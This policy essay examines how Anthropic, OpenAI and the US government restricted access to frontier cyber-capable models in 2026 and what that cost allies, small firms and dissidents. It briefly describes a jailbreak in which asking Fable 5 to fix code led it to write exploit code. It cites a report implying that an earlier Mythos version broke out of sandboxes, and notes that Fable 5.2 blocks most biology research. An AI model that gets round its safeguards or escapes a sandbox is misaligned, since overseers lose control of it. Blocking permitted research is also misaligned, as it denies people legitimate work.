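Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. Mythos is a general-purpose model, but it is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to use the model before attackers had anything similar.

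Anthropic named 11 partners for the project, all based in the United States, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also admitted more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic justified the project partly by appealing to democracy, writing that the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. But it chose partners for the importance of their software, which explains why JPMorganChase got Mythos before most allied governments did.

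The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* reports that requests then arrived from around the world, and that access had previously been confined to the US and Britain. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes two months of behind-the-scenes lobbying. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, after working with the US government and others on the expansion. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that a successful attack on any of them could be catastrophic, and that for most, it could affect more than 100 million people.

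Anthropic told IDM, an Australian trade publication, that it would not disclose the countries. Business Today (2026) repeats a Financial Times list: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. It also names NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, among the new members.

If the list is right, this expansion came closer than any other release to favouring democracies. The list includes Switzerland, which is neutral, and none of the Gulf monarchies. V-Dem rates only one of the 14 countries, India, as an autocracy. But Anthropic's stated criterion could have produced much the same list by itself, because most of the world's critical software comes from rich democracies and India.

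### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Mythos 5, available only to selected partners, had some of those safeguards removed.

Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

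Anthropic switched both versions off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). An account shows an email address and a payment card, which do not establish citizenship. Many requests also come through other companies' software, and Anthropic may know nothing about the person using it. Americans therefore lost the models too, although the order did not cover them. Michael Froman, president of the US Council on Foreign Relations, joked in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that he had no choice but to write his newsletter without Fable's help.

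The government's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one in Fable 5. By Anthropic's account, it essentially meant asking the model to read a piece of code and fix any flaws. The model found several and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws, that every model it tested could write the same code, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that unlocked Fable's cyber abilities in general.

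Almost all of this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in restoring its product. The government had some reason to be careful, since the finding came from one of Anthropic's largest investors, which has little to gain from embarrassing it. But the order didn't fit the problem well. If the jailbreak was dangerous, it was just as dangerous in the hands of an American criminal. Reuters reported, in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), that the administration feared misuse by military intelligence users in China and Russia. Anthropic already refused to serve both countries, and a spy who can evade that ban with a false identity can presumably pose as an American too.

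Allies asked for an exception, and at the G7 summit in France, Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, tried to restore access for British citizens and companies. An American official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", according to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026). The official was right if the rule was meant to keep the technology in American hands, but exempting allies would make good sense if the aim was to keep it from autocracies.

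On 26 June the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies, institutions and government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable because the government's letter did not mention it (Fortune, 2026). Releasing Mythos first, despite its fewer safeguards, is reasonable if the government was worried that Fable's safeguards might fail, since it knew who would be using Mythos.

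The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mitchell reports that Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. The company also promised selected US agencies earlier access to its models for testing, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

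Anthropic had not objected to the government having such a power. In an essay that month, Dario Amodei wrote that the state should be able to block a model if independent assessment showed its risks were unacceptable. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, points out that Amodei also wanted protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Rozenshtein calls the export letter "standardless".

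### A framework nobody can read

On the day that some Americans regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a few organisations vetted by the government. According to RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, OpenAI said this was the best way to reach a wider release, but that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

Three weeks later CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that it approves private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, a reprint of CNBC's report). *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the technology companies to the government.

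The process is officially voluntary. Trump's executive order of 2 June provides for a government review of up to 30 days before a model's release, and expressly creates no licence requirement, as the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) explains. The government uses a classified threshold to decide which models qualify, and sees them before any other "trusted partner", according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by the British defence think tank RUSI. In August the administration reportedly completed the detailed framework but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the process voluntary "in name only".

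The June order came days after the executive order, so developers have good reason to treat a White House request as more than a request. But secrecy is the bigger problem for allies, who cannot meet or negotiate a condition without knowing what it is. In mid-October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

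### The British testers

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, usually before their release. Developers give it access voluntarily. AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, but the British public later lost access to the model.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to American organisations only, and AISI did not get it. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that "no organisations outside of the US had access" (ITPro, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). British officials told the Financial Times they saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

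The companies may not have initiated this change. Politico soon reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Mint, an unnamed senior official said that the administration wanted to secure American systems first and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model".

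AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month. That does not contradict the official if American testers saw Astra first. But it makes AISI's wait for Mythos 5.1 harder to explain by the order of testing, because American organisations were already using that model.

On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that AISI would again test models before release. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan had lobbied for the change and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. AISI was by then testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*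 (2026) reports that in November AISI was among the bodies that tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Britain regained access to at least those models by lobbying, and no published rule would stop the White House from making the same request again.

### Applying for access

In October Anthropic replaced Project Glasswing's invitations with an application process for both Mythos and its most capable public models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists the terms as of early December:

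| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

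Anthropic reviews every application for the top tier "in collaboration with the US government". An Italian grid operator that wants top-tier access in effect needs a foreign government's approval, though Anthropic says most such operators need only the lowest tier.

In the October version of the rules, Anthropic said it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert the model's abilities or compel access to them. This is the closest any of these schemes comes to testing how a country is governed, since a company in an autocracy is easier to compel. Anthropic also said it is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. An allied army's contractor may therefore find it harder to get access than a civilian business such as a supermarket. That caution is sensible for a programme meant for defence, but it fits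 poorly with the claim that democracies' armed forces need the best AI.

OpenAI has sorted users in a similar way. In June, Axios described a two-tier system in which the company vetted security researchers and organisations for its cyber models. By early July, OpenAI had set up "Trusted Access for Cyber" partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea and EU institutions, and it described a growing partnership with Britain. All the countries on this list are both democracies and American allies, so we cannot tell from it whether democracy or alliance mattered. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it would give the model's full cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

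### Who was admitted and who decided

| Case in 2026 | Admitted | Refused | Who decided | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 11 named partners, all American, and over 40 others | Everyone else | Anthropic | Vetting, by importance of software |
| Mythos Preview, 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries | Everyone else | Anthropic, after working with the US government | Vetting, mostly in democracies |
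| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | US citizens by law, nobody in practice | All foreign nationals | US government | Nationality |
| Mythos 5, 26 June | Over 100 US organisations | Allies and the public | US government | Nationality and vetting |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June | A small group of partners | The public | OpenAI, at the government's request | Vetting |
| Fable 5, 1 July | The public | Countries Anthropic does not serve | US government, then Anthropic | Country bans |
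| Mythos 5.1, September | US organisations | Everyone abroad, including AISI | Anthropic, with a reported White House request | Nationality |
| Full cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra, September | A small group of testers | The public | OpenAI | Vetting |
| Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, from October | Verified applicants | Unverified applicants | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Vetting |
| Testing before release, from October | AISI | — | US government, after British lobbying | Alliance |

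When developers in these cases decided who got access, they mostly vetted individual organisations. The US government mostly separated Americans from everyone else, and it treated alliance as a reason for an exception in only one case. No government or company announced a rule that admitted democracies and refused autocracies.

### The case for America first

The official who defended the policy to Politico gave a serious reason for it. A model that finds software flaws will find them in American systems too, and every foreign government that tests the model learns what it can do. Washington wants to repair its own systems before foreign governments run those tests, as most governments in its position probably would.

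According to an update from Anthropic, the first Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, with most partners finding hundreds each within a month. By June the slow part was checking and fixing the flaws, so the time available for repairs matters.

The other reason is leakage. As with distillation, a foreign government may need only access to the working model, a point Just Security makes about controlled weapons technology. Every new account is one more that a thief could take over. That favours a small number of users with good security, and a Swedish telecoms company may have better security than an American one. The US government already draws finer distinctions in its chip controls. Its November rule added licence requirements for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand because of the risk of chips being diverted there, according to Dechert's *New AI Export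 Controls* (2026).

### What it costs the allies

If an American company uses Mythos to find a flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, the maintainers publish a fix. A hospital in Denmark can install it as easily as one in Ohio, so allies get a good part of the benefit without access to the model. They have to install fixes quickly, though, because attackers study each one to find out what was wrong.

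But when only one organisation uses a piece of software, such as a booking system that a national railway wrote for itself, nobody will repair its flaws unless that organisation, or somebody working for it, has a capable model. Governments have a lot of software like this. Two British government pilots using frontier AI found more than 1,000 potential flaws, according to Narayan.

The length of the delay matters because it cuts into the time allies have to prepare. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If that was right, an ally that waited 30 days for an American review would lose between 8 and 16 per cent of that time. Most allies could accept that, but they could not plan around an open-ended exclusion, and in June and September nobody told them when it would end.

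An ally loses less if it is refused only the strongest model. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 flaws that other people had already published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off found 81.3 per cent, about 150 fewer. The company was testing its own models, and some of the flaws may have been in their training data, but the results suggest that an ally with verified access to Opus would not be helpless. An ally with only the public version would be considerably worse off, because its safeguards block much of this work.

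Excluding AISI also disadvantages Americans. Testers who work separately tend to find different weaknesses, and Fable 5's jailbreak was found at Amazon after US officials, AISI and several private organisations had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours. AISI might not have found anything in Mythos 5.1, but the US gave up the chance to find out before release. A better objection to admitting AISI is that the British government might pass what AISI learned to its own spies. But Britain and the United States already share a lot of their most sensitive intelligence, so the added risk seems small.

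Critics in the United States worry more about losing customers. War on the Rocks, a defence journal, argues that each unpredictable pause pushes companies and governments towards Chinese models, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. Open-weight models are particularly attractive because no government can switch them off once someone has downloaded them. There is no good evidence yet that the 19-day shutdown in June made many customers switch, and any who did would have had to accept a weaker model. The argument would be stronger after a second or third shutdown.

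Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* predicts that allies will get broad access to models below the frontier and more selective access to the top models, with different terms for each partner. It says this arrangement will work only while American models are clearly better and the terms are credible enough for allies to stay. An ally that could lose access to a model within a month has to plan for doing without it.

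### Models of their own

Even as he announced the good news, Narayan warned that a country relying on technology from elsewhere must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also argued that Britain needs to develop more technology itself, as LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports. Andy Burnham, who had succeeded Starmer as prime minister, offered Britain as an "honest broker" that would draw up a single set of global standards for frontier AI, and planned to make this the main focus of its G20 presidency. Trump opposes global rules, so the plan may get more support from other allied governments than from Washington.

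EU bodies, Japan and most of the other allies have sought access to American models through Project Glasswing and OpenAI's partnerships. They have also been funding alternatives since well before June 2026. Japan has subsidised computing power for its own developers since 2024. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, South Korea chose five teams to build national models, and Britain set aside up to £500 million for a unit to support domestic AI.

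These sums are small next to those in the United States. Anthropic's share offering in November raised more than a hundred times the budget of the British unit. The European centres would also depend largely on American chips, which Washington can also restrict. A middle-sized democracy is therefore unlikely to match the American frontier by itself. It could more realistically keep a good model of its own for essential work, perhaps based on an open-weight one, and use American models for the rest. The French company Mistral gives Europe a start. Such a model would be less capable than Mythos, but it would remain available after an order like the one in June.

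### Small firms and researchers

Users in an admitted country must still meet other conditions. A small company that tests other firms' security may lack the accreditation Anthropic looks for. Without it, the company can get Red Team Access only if it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two testers with recognised certificates, and supplies a recent report, contract or client reference. These requirements are not unreasonable, since a criminal could easily register a company and call it a security firm. But they exclude a new firm however good its staff are, while established competitors can use the stronger tools to win its clients.

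Companies that pay for Anthropic's Enterprise plan can also have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through Claude Security without joining the verification programme, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic has tried to help some of those with less money. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that it set up a $35 million fund of free credits for open-source developers, and StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a $15 million programme for American state, local and tribal governments. A town council in Portugal does not qualify for the second programme, even if its computers are as old as those of a council in Texas.

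Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier, so those who work on exploits have to join an organisation or use something else. Biologists face a similar barrier, because Fable 5.2 blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model. Organisations that need the stronger model must apply through a separate life sciences programme. Anthropic says it has cut these blocks by about 40 per cent since the previous version.

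### Foreigners at home, dissidents abroad

Under the June order, an engineer born in Tehran who had become an American citizen could use Fable 5, but a British colleague in the same office could not. US export rules have long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, but they normally exempt permanent residents and refugees. Anthropic did not mention such an exemption in its description of the order.

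Greenberg Traurig advised companies to work out which of their foreign employees could reach the models, including through other software. Foreign employees at Anthropic could no longer use the model they had helped to build. If such orders become common, employers will have a reason to prefer citizens for any job that needs the best AI. That would hurt American developers in particular, because they recruit researchers from around the world.

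People who oppose autocracies from within get the least access, because Anthropic's country bans apply to dissidents as well as to officials. The Chinese army and Chinese dissidents can both use DeepSeek instead, but it is less useful to dissidents because its app avoids discussing subjects such as the Tiananmen massacre. A developer cannot easily give dissidents access without also giving it to police officers who pose as dissidents.

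Exiles can use the public models and can apply for Defense Access as individuals. They would have to supply a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie, and let Anthropic retain their data. An Iranian journalist in Berlin, for example, may have only an expired passport, and she may have good reason not to leave a record of her work with a foreign company.

A developer could help her through organisations that it can verify. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, has examined activists' phones for government spyware for years. Defense Access covers this kind of malware analysis, but the lab could not have used Mythos 5.1 in September because it is Canadian.
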